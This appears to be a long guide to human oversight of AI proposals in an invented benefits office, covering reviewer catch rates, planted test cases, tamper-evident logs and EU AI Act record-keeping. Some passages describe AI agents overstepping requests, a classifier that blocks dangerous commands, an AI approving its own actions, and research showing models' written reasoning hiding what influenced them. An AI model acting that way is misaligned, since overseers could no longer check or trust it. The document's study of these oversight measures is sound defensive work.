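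The obvious objection is that organisations buy AI to save time. Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike friction, but the three objections they answer at length are that people will adapt, that better tools will be enough, and that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They do not estimate how many working hours the friction would add.

Suppose a provisional view and a written reason add six minutes to each of the 500 deductions and fraud referrals that the benefits office reviews in a month. The extra 50 hours would cost 2,000 euros at 40 euros an hour. The harmful proposals among the 500 would cost 115,000 euros if nobody stopped them. The extra time pays for itself if it lets the reviewers prevent another 1.7% of that loss without refusing more good proposals. This looks achievable given the size of the effect that Tao and colleagues found.

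The office should not add the same six minutes to all 1,000 instalment plans, because that would cost 4,000 euros a month, as much as all the harm those plans could do. It should reserve the full procedure for the serious classes and pay for the extra hours. Two reviewers who already have 250 hours of work cannot fit in another 50, and if they rush, they may rely more on the AI, as the pathologists did.

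### Physicians reviewing a medical AI

Google researchers studied what experienced professionals do with proposals that are usually good. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) had actors play patients and describe symptoms in text chats with an AI called g-AMIE. g-AMIE could ask questions but not give individual medical advice. After each chat, it drafted a message to the patient and a case note with a diagnosis and plan.

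A primary care physician then reviewed the draft. The screen showed the full conversation beside the note, so the physician could check each claim against it. The physician could also edit the text, and then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The reviewers had a median of 12 years' experience. For comparison, less experienced physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants conducted the same 60 consultations under the same rules. The reviewers did not know who had written each draft.

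The reviewers accepted g-AMIE's message, sometimes after editing it, in 56 of the 60 scenarios. But when independent physicians compared the diagnoses before and after editing, they judged that the edits had improved 4 and made 13 worse. Edits improved 12 of the less experienced physicians' diagnoses and 10 of those from the nurses and assistants. One likely reason for the difference is that g-AMIE's drafts left less to improve. According to an automatic rater, its first diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the less experienced physicians and 63.3% for the nurses and assistants.

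The review was still of some use, since Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up. Many other edits only shortened its long notes, and the researchers suspect that reviewers and raters had different ideas of a good note. But a reviewer who changes a good proposal on a hunch can make it worse, so reviewers need a reason to edit a proposal as much as they need one to approve it.

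Physicians reviewing g-AMIE's work, even with a prepared note, needed about 60% of the time that a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. Some said in interviews that they wanted more ways to escalate a case or contact the patient directly.

The 93.3% acceptance rate does not measure how well physicians catch errors, because the same rate would be excellent if all the accepted drafts were sound and alarming if many were dangerous. The consultations were also simulated, so the results may not carry over to a clinic, where physicians have real patients and less time.

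### Air Force plans by the thousand

The US Air Force's DASH experiments involve an AI that proposes far more options than people can read. In simulated battles in Las Vegas, software teams and military crews compare AI-generated plans with plans people make on their own.

In the second experiment, the software matched weapons to targets. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the tools answered in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people did. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Henley says their accuracy was "on par with human performance".

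Major General Robert Claude, who was involved in the programme, was less positive. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he says that AI tools produced ten plans in roughly eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. But the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and he concludes that people will have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

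Both accounts could be right if people's plans also had many faults. In the third experiment, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people took around 19 minutes and only 48% of their plans were viable. The best AI tool took under a minute, and 97% of its plans were viable. These figures compare the best software with typical human performance, and they are initial results from a press release. The simulation also did not fully include weather, because staff announced its effects by hand. The result therefore gives little reassurance about the kind of error Claude described.

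These percentages measure how good the options were, not whether reviewers caught the bad ones. Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (U.S. Air Force, 2026), the official account of a later experiment in July 2026, gives no figures for viability or errors.

With 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, a commander would have 300 options per problem. If 97% were viable, nine would not be, and nobody could find those nine by reading all 300 in a few minutes. The optimizer's curse is also severe at this scale. Under the same assumptions as before, the best-looking of 300 options seems worth about 4.1 standard deviations but is worth about 2.0. The commander would do better to study a few different kinds of plan after software has removed those that fail fixed tests.

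### A second AI as critic

A second AI can also help by looking for reasons to refuse a proposal and showing them to the reviewer. In the man's case, it might point out that nobody has read the scanned letter. Its objections would be most useful after the reviewer has formed his own view, and each should link to its evidence so that he can check it quickly.

Recent systems contain parts of this idea. In g-AMIE, a second agent checks every message for individual medical advice before the patient sees it, and can rewrite it up to three times. Raters found no such advice in 90% of g-AMIE's consultations, about the same as for the nurses and assistants and well above the 71.7% for the less experienced physicians. But g-AMIE also instructs the first agent to avoid such advice, so the 90% figure doesn't isolate the second agent's contribution. DOCUEVAL uses an AI's evaluation to challenge one that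 a person has already finished. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's summary of its work with the raw log, which would expose claims about actions the agent never took.

None of this work measured whether a critic helps people stop more bad proposals, so an office should treat using one as an experiment. The critic can miss what the proposer missed, especially if both use the same model. If neither can read handwriting, both will report that the man never wrote. A critic can also raise so many weak objections that the reviewer starts to ignore them, or persuade the reviewer to refuse a sound proposal. The office could run the critic on a random half of the fraud referrals and compare how many bad and good referrals reviewers refuse with and without it.

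## Testing whether reviewers catch bad proposals

The benefits office can follow every step of a careful review and still not know how many harmful proposals its reviewers stop, because its log shows only how often they approve. Suppose, again using invented figures, that they approve 466 of the month's 500 proposed deductions and fraud referrals, or 93.2%. The quality of their work depends on whether the 34 proposals they refused included the harmful ones.

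### Catch rate and false rejection rate

Of the 500 proposals, 25 are harmful. The table shows one way the reviewers could have arrived at 466 approvals.

| | Harmful proposals | Sound proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers stop it | 15 | 19 |
| Reviewers let it through | 10 | 456 |
| Total | 25 | 475 |

Reviewers here caught 15 of the 25 bad proposals, a catch rate of 60%, and rejected 19 of the 475 sound ones, a false rejection rate of 4%. If all 34 rejected proposals had been sound, the approval rate would still be 93.2%, but the catch rate would be zero.

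The office needs both rates because a reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, combine the two in a standard measure of how well someone tells good cases from bad:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who guesses scores 0. A reviewer who catches 50% of harmful proposals and refuses 3% of sound ones scores 1.88, and one who catches 70% and refuses 10% scores 1.81. The second reviewer is stricter but no better at telling harmful proposals from sound ones. For fraud referrals, the office should prefer the stricter reviewer, because a missed harmful referral costs 7,000 euros and a wrong refusal costs 200.

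The office also has to decide what counts as stopping a bad proposal. If a claimant can afford 50 euros a month, a reviewer who cuts her deduction from 95 to 90 hasn't stopped it. The office also needs to count escalations separately, because otherwise a reviewer who escalates every file will appear to catch every bad proposal.

Planners often have to assume what share of errors reviewers will catch because nobody has measured it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment errors in US food aid, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors an AI flags. In simulations where reviewers checked only the flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reached the target when reviewers corrected 60% of these errors, and 21 did when they corrected all of them.

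### A dangerous command in 1,053 sessions

In an experiment described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic measured how often people catch dangerous commands from its coding agent, Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and had them work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

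The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with the length of the session.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 commands that the classifier allowed. The other counts follow by subtraction.

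| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or the classifier could veto a command, together they would have stopped 943, raising the catch rate from 89.0% for the classifier alone to 89.6%. The gain was small because the testers tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. They stopped only 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but would have stopped about 16 if the two had failed independently.

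In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Neither figure measures how often people catch bad proposals, since most prompts are probably for safe commands and a user can reject a sound plan after a change of mind. But the gap suggests that people object more often when given something substantial to read. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in a survey of 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. An office therefore can't assume that someone who reviews deductions well also reviews fraud referrals well.

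Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result in an announcement that auto mode would become the default. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose. Each saw one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show whether some people are reliably good at catching them. The announcement does not say whether the timing of the command was randomized, so part of the decline from 17% to 5% could reflect differences between fast and slow workers. It also gives no false rejection rate for the testers or the classifier, even though a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

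Test results may depend heavily on whether participants have a stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many experiments showing automation bias used crowd workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. When experts did tasks similar to their own work, the bias was much weaker or absent.

Anthropic's other comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline flagged. A severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result, but the evidence is less firm than it looks because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

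Willison (2026), who blogs about software and AI, accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. But he points out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He would rather run agents without access to anything that could do harm. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

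### Where people did catch mistakes

Staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better at handling a faulty tool. They decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. For the highest risks, the screen showed a "mandatory" label, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. A technical fault produced wrong scores in some cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen.

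Workers investigated almost 60% of calls when the screen showed a score from 11 to 15 but the correct score was higher. They investigated about 30% of other calls with displayed scores in that range. Their extra caution was justified, because more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

The workers were less successful when the tool overstated the risk. They investigated 66% of all calls labeled "mandatory" and 57% of those where the label was wrong, so they noticed some of the errors but still investigated most of the wrongly labeled calls.

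De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary the conditions, so they can only suggest why workers corrected so many scores. The workers heard the call and could look up the original records, which were right even where the score was wrong. They had also learned to judge calls before the tool existed. Some may have acted on what the caller told them without realising that the score was wrong. That protects a child just as well, and the benefits office wants the same kind of help from a reviewer who reads about a claimant's rent arrears in a phone note.

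Such experience may fade. Gan and Gan cite a 2025 field study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can become cancerous. After hospitals introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found such growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so changes in patients or effort could explain some of the drop.

People without special training can also catch many bad actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people approved or denied each of 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a pass to an airport lounge. Participants denied 59.6% of these and approved 94.1% of the actions the task required, a false rejection rate of about 6%.

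Results for individual actions varied widely around that average. Thirty of the 34 participants approved an unrequested call to the airport, while only seven approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. The participants had an easier task than Anthropic's testers, because they read plain descriptions, worked for a short session and saw a bad action in more than a third of the prompts. Nobody has run the two experiments under the same conditions, so it is unclear how much each of these differences mattered.

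Reviewers' own assessments of their performance can't replace a test. In another of Yan's designs, people who set standing rules beforehand blocked fewer unrequested actions than people who approved every action, but reported about as much control. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an eye-tracking study that found a gap between how developers meant to review code and how they reviewed it.

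### When errors are rare

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

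According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and decide sooner that no target is present. They also raise fewer false alarms, so part of the effect of rarity is to make them less willing to report a target, even if they could still recognise one.

In the benefits office, 5% of deductions and fraud referrals are harmful. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of real targets in cancer screening and baggage checks much lower, at well below 1%. Reading a file also differs from searching an image. Still, a reviewer who finds nothing wrong in 19 of 20 files has a similar reason to stop looking early.

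The rarity of harmful proposals affects how the office should test its reviewers. If it planted 96 harmful proposals in one month, the harmful share would rise from 5% to 20%, and the reviewers might catch a higher proportion than they normally do. Planting eight a month would raise the share only to 6.5%, but the test would take a year. At 30 minutes a file, reviewing those eight would take four hours a month.

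Planted cases may not improve reviewers' performance. *Individual differences* describes seven remedies for missed rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. The office should plant cases to measure the catch rate but should not count on them to raise it.

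### Planting the test cases

The office can build test cases from old proposals that later proved harmful, for example when the claimant won an appeal. Someone other than the reviewers changes the names and dates. Each proposal must stay within the limits, or the software will block it before a reviewer sees it.

The cases should include missing evidence as well as wrong figures. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The equivalent in the benefits office would be a fraud referral whose summary leaves out the man's letter about his new job. Litvak does not know how closely his errors resemble those in real papers. The office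 has the same problem, so its catch rate will hold only for the kinds of error it plants.

Reviewers should know that the office tests them but not which files are tests. A planted file has to arrive through the usual queue with all its documents. A hidden mark prevents the payment system from carrying out the proposal, whatever the reviewer decides. Reviewers sometimes call claimants, so the phone number in a planted file should reach the test team, not a member of the public.

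Reviewers should be tested on cases they did not see in training. After Anthropic's classifier missed some attacks written by Apollo Research, Anthropic strengthened it, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version missed, which suggests that it had not just learned the earlier examples.

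The number of planted cases depends on how precise the result has to be. For a catch rate near p and a margin of error m, the usual formula at 95% confidence is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

With p = 0.5 and m = 0.1, n is about 96. If reviewers catch 48 of 96 planted cases, their true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%. Reducing the margin to five points requires 384 cases. If two reviewers split the 96 cases equally, the margin for each is about 14 points, so the test is much more useful for estimating the office's overall catch rate than for comparing reviewers. Estimating a separate catch rate for fraud referrals to within ten points requires 96 planted cases of that type.

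To estimate the false rejection rate, the office also needs cases it knows are good. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 bad cases and 100 good ones give d′ with a standard error of about 0.25, far too large to distinguish the reviewers who scored 1.88 and 1.81. Using 400 good cases reduces the error to 0.16. Good cases are easier to find than bad ones, so adding more of them is often the easiest way to make the test more precise.

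Gan and Gan also recommend testing people with and without the automated aid. The office could leave the AI's proposal out of some planted files and ask reviewers what to do. If reviewers usually find the problem in these files but approve the AI's proposal in similar ones, the cause is probably automation bias, and more training in benefits law won't help much.

### Review times and override rates

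Results can take a year, but some warning signs, such as very short review times, appear sooner. ProPublica's 2023 article *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* describes how a large US health insurer used software to flag claims whose tests or treatments did not match the diagnoses on its list. Doctors then signed off on the denials. According to internal documents, over two months in 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

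Cigna disputed the account, saying that the process speeds up payment for routine tests and doesn't deny anyone care because it takes place after treatment. But a doctor can't read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so any protection patients had must have come from the software's rules rather than the doctors' signatures. The 1.2-second average doesn't show how many denials were wrong. Finding that out would require checking the denied claims.

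The benefits office can set a minimum review time for each kind of file by timing how long it takes to open and read the necessary documents. If a fraud referral takes six minutes to read and a reviewer approves most referrals in under a minute, a manager should look into it at once. Long times are much less informative, because a file can stay open while the reviewer is away.

Override rates by reviewer can reveal similar problems, provided the office assigns files at random. Suppose two reviewers handle 250 files each and together override 34, an average of 17 each. Chance alone would often produce anything from 9 to 25, so a gap between 14 and 20 is weak evidence of a real difference. If one reviewer has no overrides, the two are almost certainly reviewing differently. But the one with more overrides may be refusing sound proposals, and only planted cases or a second look at the refused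 files can show whether that is happening.

Managers shouldn't set a target for overrides. A reviewer who needs three more by Friday will find three sound proposals to refuse.

### What to change after a poor result

If the office's reviewers caught only 13.6% of harmful proposals, the same rate as Anthropic's testers, they would stop three or four of the month's 25. The remedy depends on where the failures occur.

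If the catch rate falls during the day, reviewers need shorter sessions or fewer files. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that every extra request uses attention that reviewers may need for a dangerous one.

If the catch rate is low from the first file, the screen may be the cause. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. The equivalent in the benefits office is a screen that shows a deduction code but not how much money the claimant will have left.

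Rejecting a proposal should also take no more work than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort.

For fraud referrals, the office can add a second reviewer who does not see the first one's decision. This costs 2,000 euros a month for 100 referrals. If each reviewer catches half of the ten harmful referrals and their mistakes are unrelated, the second one stops another 2.5 on average, preventing losses of 17,500 euros. Two colleagues with the same training will probably overlook some of the same harmful referrals, so the office should test them as a pair.

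The office has to test again after any change. With 96 planted cases before and 96 after, it can be confident of an improvement only if the catch rate rises by at least about 14 percentage points. Until then, it should keep the actions with the worst results out of the AI's permitted set and have officers handle those files themselves.

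## What to record about each decision

The benefits office can use planted test cases to measure how well its reviewers work in general. But when a claimant appeals a year after a decision, an investigator has to find out what happened in that one case. By then the reviewer has handled about 3,000 other files and the supplier may have replaced the model, so the investigator has to rely on what the software stored at the time of the decision.

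### The questions an investigator will ask

The table lists those questions as fields. The last column shows the entries for the claimant who owed 900 euros because the office entered her pay rise late. As before, every detail is invented.

| Question | What to record | Her record |
|---|---|---|
| What did the office know? | The data and documents the AI read, with their versions, and those it did not read | Debt €900, income €950, notice sent 1 April. The AI did not read the phone note of 20 April |
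| What did the AI propose? | Every proposal, the written reason, and the version of the model and its instructions | 4 May, 10:02: deduction of €150 × 6, then €75 × 12. "Income is stable." Model 4.2, instructions 17 |
| What did the software block, or the AI leave out? | Each refusal, the test behind it, and the version of the limits | €150 × 6: over the cap and the budget. Waiver: over the officer's €300. Fraud referral: she had reported the pay rise. Limits 31 |
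| What did the reviewer see? | The full menu in the order shown, the documents he opened, and the last date for a change | Waiver (unavailable), instalments of €60 × 15, deduction of €75 × 12 (AI's choice), fraud referral (unavailable), none of these, escalate. He opened the payroll data and the phone note |
| Who decided, and why? | Identity, authority, provisional view, time spent, edits, reason, signature | Reviewer 08. Provisional view: instalments, unsure. 26 minutes. Changed to instalments of €45 × 20. "Phone note of 20 April: behind with rent" |
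| What did the office do? | The exact call to the payment system, its result, and any retries | 10:41: plan of €45 × 20 on her account, first payment 1 June. Accepted at the first attempt |
| What followed? | Payments, complaints, appeals, corrections | 1 November: all six payments so far received, no appeal |

The record includes version numbers because the model and the limits both change. If the office later lets officers waive debts of up to 1,000 euros, an investigator will wonder why the reviewer did not waive this one. Version 31 of the limits shows that he could waive no more than 300 euros that day.

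The record should also hold the figures the AI used, or point to a saved copy of them. A link to the claimant's file is not enough, because a colleague may correct her income in July, and the AI's proposal from May would then look wrong.

Refused proposals are worth recording even though they harmed nobody. If the AI first proposes 150 euros in most files and is refused, the approved plans won't show that tendency. Where the software masks forbidden actions instead of refusing them, the record should include the probabilities the model gave those actions before masking.

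The approved action and the executed call belong in separate fields because they can differ. A payment system might apply the plan to an old account, and a log that held only the approval would not show the error.

Some facts are lost unless the software stores them immediately. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026), a post on a European Commission discussion site, gives the example of a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital can usually show that the clinician overrode it, but often not what the clinician saw or whether intervention was still possible. Priem, replying to Phiri, points out that later paperwork cannot reconstruct those two facts. This is opinion, and Phiri promotes a framework for such records, but the point is sound. In the benefits office, the software can save the contents of the screen and the date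 the payment run will start.

### One identifier for all the entries

Several systems record entries about the same decision, so the entries need a shared identifier. The software creates one, such as D-4417, when the AI opens the claimant's file, and every system attaches it to its entries about that decision. The two proposals have their own identifiers, D-4417-1 and D-4417-2, so that the refusal stays linked to the 150-euro proposal. The claimant's own number isn't enough to identify the decision, because she may have several under way at once.

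The payment system has to store the identifier too. Without it, an investigator must match entries by date and amount, which fails when two claimants start a 45-euro plan on the same morning.

Timestamps alone can put events in the wrong order. A draft international standard on AI logging, which iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2025) previews, recommends that entries carry timestamps and appear in the order of the events where that is technically feasible. But if the payment system's clock runs ten seconds slow, the plan can seem to start before the reviewer approved it. The software can avoid this by numbering the entries and recording in each one the number of the entry that led to it, so that the call to the payment system includes the number of the approval.

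The link between a decision and its outcome is the easiest to lose, because an appeal may arrive a year later in another department. If the office prints the decision's reference number, D-4417, on the letter that tells the claimant about her plan, she or her adviser will probably quote it in the appeal.

### Proving who approved what

A field that reads "approved by reviewer 08" proves only that some software wrote those words. Reviewers leave screens unlocked and share passwords, and an AI that can operate the review screen can press "approve" itself.

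A digital signature is better evidence. The reviewer carries a small device that holds a secret number, the private key, which never leaves it. The process has four steps:

1. The software writes out the exact action: D-4417, her account, 45 euros, twenty months, first payment on 1 June.
2. The reviewer unlocks the device with a PIN or fingerprint, and the device uses the private key to compute a signature from that text.
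3. The payment system checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them.
4. If the signature is valid and D-4417 has no plan yet, the payment system sets up the plan.

If anyone changes 45 euros to 450 after step 2, the check fails. Because the text includes the identifier, nobody can reuse the signature for a second plan. The AI can't sign because it has neither the device nor the PIN. The office also needs a register of who held which device on which day. Without it, the office can prove that a device was used to approve the plan, but not who held that device.

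A signature does not prove that the reviewer read the file or saw what he signed. A faulty screen could display 45 euros and send 450 to the signing device. For fraud referrals, that device could have its own small display showing the action and the name of the person being referred. The office can also have the reviewer sign a saved copy of the screen along with the action, which ties his approval to the menu in front of him.

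### How a hash chain exposes later changes

An office that has made a bad decision has a motive to alter its log, and a hash chain makes this hard to do unnoticed. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. The widely used SHA-256 produces a code of 64 characters. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different code, and nobody has ever found two texts with the same code.

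Each log entry stores a hash of its own content together with the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the content of entry i, and H is the hash function. The table shows a chain with invented codes, shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI proposes €150 × 6 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Software refuses, over the cap | 7c1e | a94b |
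| 3 | AI proposes €75 × 12 | a94b | 30d2 |
| 4 | Reviewer changes it to €45 × 20 | 30d2 | e5f8 |

Suppose a manager later edits entry 2 to hide the refusal. An auditor who recalculates its hash gets 19c0 instead of a94b. If the manager also replaces the stored hash, the new hash won't match the a94b in entry 3.

Someone with full control of the log can get around this by recalculating every hash from entry 2 onwards, which takes seconds. The office therefore has to keep a copy of the latest hash where it can't alter it, for example by sending it to an outside auditor every evening. That one hash is enough to check every entry up to that point. If a manager rewrites the entries in June, the final hash for 4 May will no longer match the auditor's copy. The auditor can also use the copy to detect deletion of the last entries, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain. Changes made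 to an entry before that evening's copy is sent still go undetected, so an office that worries about them should send the hash every hour.

Checking the chain won't detect an event that nobody logged. If a technician sets up a deduction directly in the payment system, the chain stays intact but has no entry for it. To find these gaps, the office can compare the payment system's list of plans with the decision identifiers each month and investigate every plan without one.

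Entries that were false from the start are harder to find. In the case of the man whose handwritten letter reported his new job, the software might have logged "whole file searched" even though it had skipped the scanned letter. The chain would preserve that false entry unchanged. A log from another system, such as the document store, can help because it would have no record of the AI opening the letter.

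The log can also fail at the moment of a decision. If the software refuses to act without a stored record, as in the Faramesh design, a failure of the log stops all new plans. This is acceptable for the office, because recovering a debt can wait. A hospital may need a local backup log instead. The draft that iTeh Standards previews requires technical documentation to specify how the system handles failures, such as a log that runs out of memory.

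### What the AI's written reasons are worth

The claimant's record includes the AI's reason for the deduction, "Income is stable." The record is good evidence that the model wrote that sentence, but weaker evidence that stable income led to the proposal. A language model generates explanations the same way it generates other text, so they are not guaranteed to match the process behind its choice. Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it matches that process.

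In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at an answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The unfaithful explanations were longer on average than the faithful ones, so an investigator shouldn't assume that a detailed explanation is honest.

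Models also give inconsistent answers without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues asked models whether X was larger than Y and, separately, whether Y was larger than X. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate of these contradictions ranged from 13% of question pairs for one small model to 0.04% for the best model.

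METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, got a different result when it repeated the hint experiment in 2025 with hints that a model could use only by working through several steps. The written reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used them. Written reasoning is therefore more informative when the task is too hard to do without it. Choosing between a deduction and instalments is probably not that hard, so the benefits office's case is closer to the first experiment. All these models are old, and the percentages may not hold for the one the office uses.

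The office can test a stated reason by running the model again. Suppose it proposes a deduction in 18 of 20 runs on the claimant's original data. The investigator then changes only her income, from stable to irregular, and runs it another 20 times. If the model still proposes a deduction 17 times, stable income can't have mattered much. The investigator can also vary the size of the debt or the claimant's nationality. These tests require the stored data, the instructions and the exact version of the model, so the office should get its supplier to agree to keep old versions available. The results show how the model tends to behave on such a file, but can't prove what led to its proposal on 4 May.

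An AI's statements about its actions are much easier to check than its statements about its motives, because the raw log shows whether it opened a document it claims to have searched.

People also give reasons that are not their real ones. A reviewer may approve a proposal because it is late on Friday, then record a more acceptable reason. His provisional view is more reliable in one respect, because he recorded it before he saw the AI's answer.

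### What EU law requires

If the office were in the EU, its AI would probably count as high-risk under the AI Act, because Annex III (artificialintelligenceact.eu) includes systems that public authorities use to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" essential benefits. Three provisions of the Act would then govern the logs. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's edition of the amended Act, contains their full wording.

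Article 12 requires the system to be designed so that it can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping the provider (the office's supplier) monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer (the office) monitor it in use.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.

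Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Logs for these systems must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute's *record keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record for other systems.

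Six months is also too short for the benefits office. The claimant's plan runs for twenty months, and by early November she has made six payments. If the office deleted the logs of 4 May then, it could never use them to check whether 45 euros was a good decision. Since the retention period has to suit the system's purpose, the office should keep the logs at least until the plan has ended and the time for an appeal has passed.

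Articles 19 and 26(6) cover logs that the AI system generates automatically, which may not include a reason the reviewer types into separate case software. If the supplier stores the logs on its own servers, they may not be under the office's control, so the contract should entitle the office to copies. The provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, so an investigator might be able to study how the model worked long after the office had lawfully deleted its record of the model's proposals.

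The EU's July 2026 amending regulation, on EUR-Lex, postpones Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the Act without changing their text. They apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* also notes, to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. A system already in use by then is normally exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For some products, the Commission may limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 where product law already gives equal protection, though this doesn't affect a benefits office.

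### Two draft standards

The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 and the European standard prEN 18229-1, both on AI logging, may eventually supply the detail that Article 12 leaves out. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment, but neither was finished. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, lists a 2026 version of the international text. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as the European standard's publication date.

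Only previews of the drafts are free. The preview of the international one dates from November 2025, so the final draft may differ. The preview divides the triggers for logging into normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. An entry can include the time, source, event type, data and severity level, and the event types mentioned include a user override. Logs must let people trace connections between events, but only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. Other chapters cover required and recommended information, storage and access.

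The European draft is closer to the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has chapters on identifying and continually reassessing the events to log, storing and retaining logs, and protecting logs and privacy. It groups events by the purposes in Article 12 and takes some of its requirements from the international standard. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) also includes a table of "traceability levels".

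The EU draft is intended for harmonisation under the Act, according to VDE, a German technology association. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Until then, the office has to justify its own choice of fields, and the seven questions are a reasonable basis for that.

### Privacy, staff and cost

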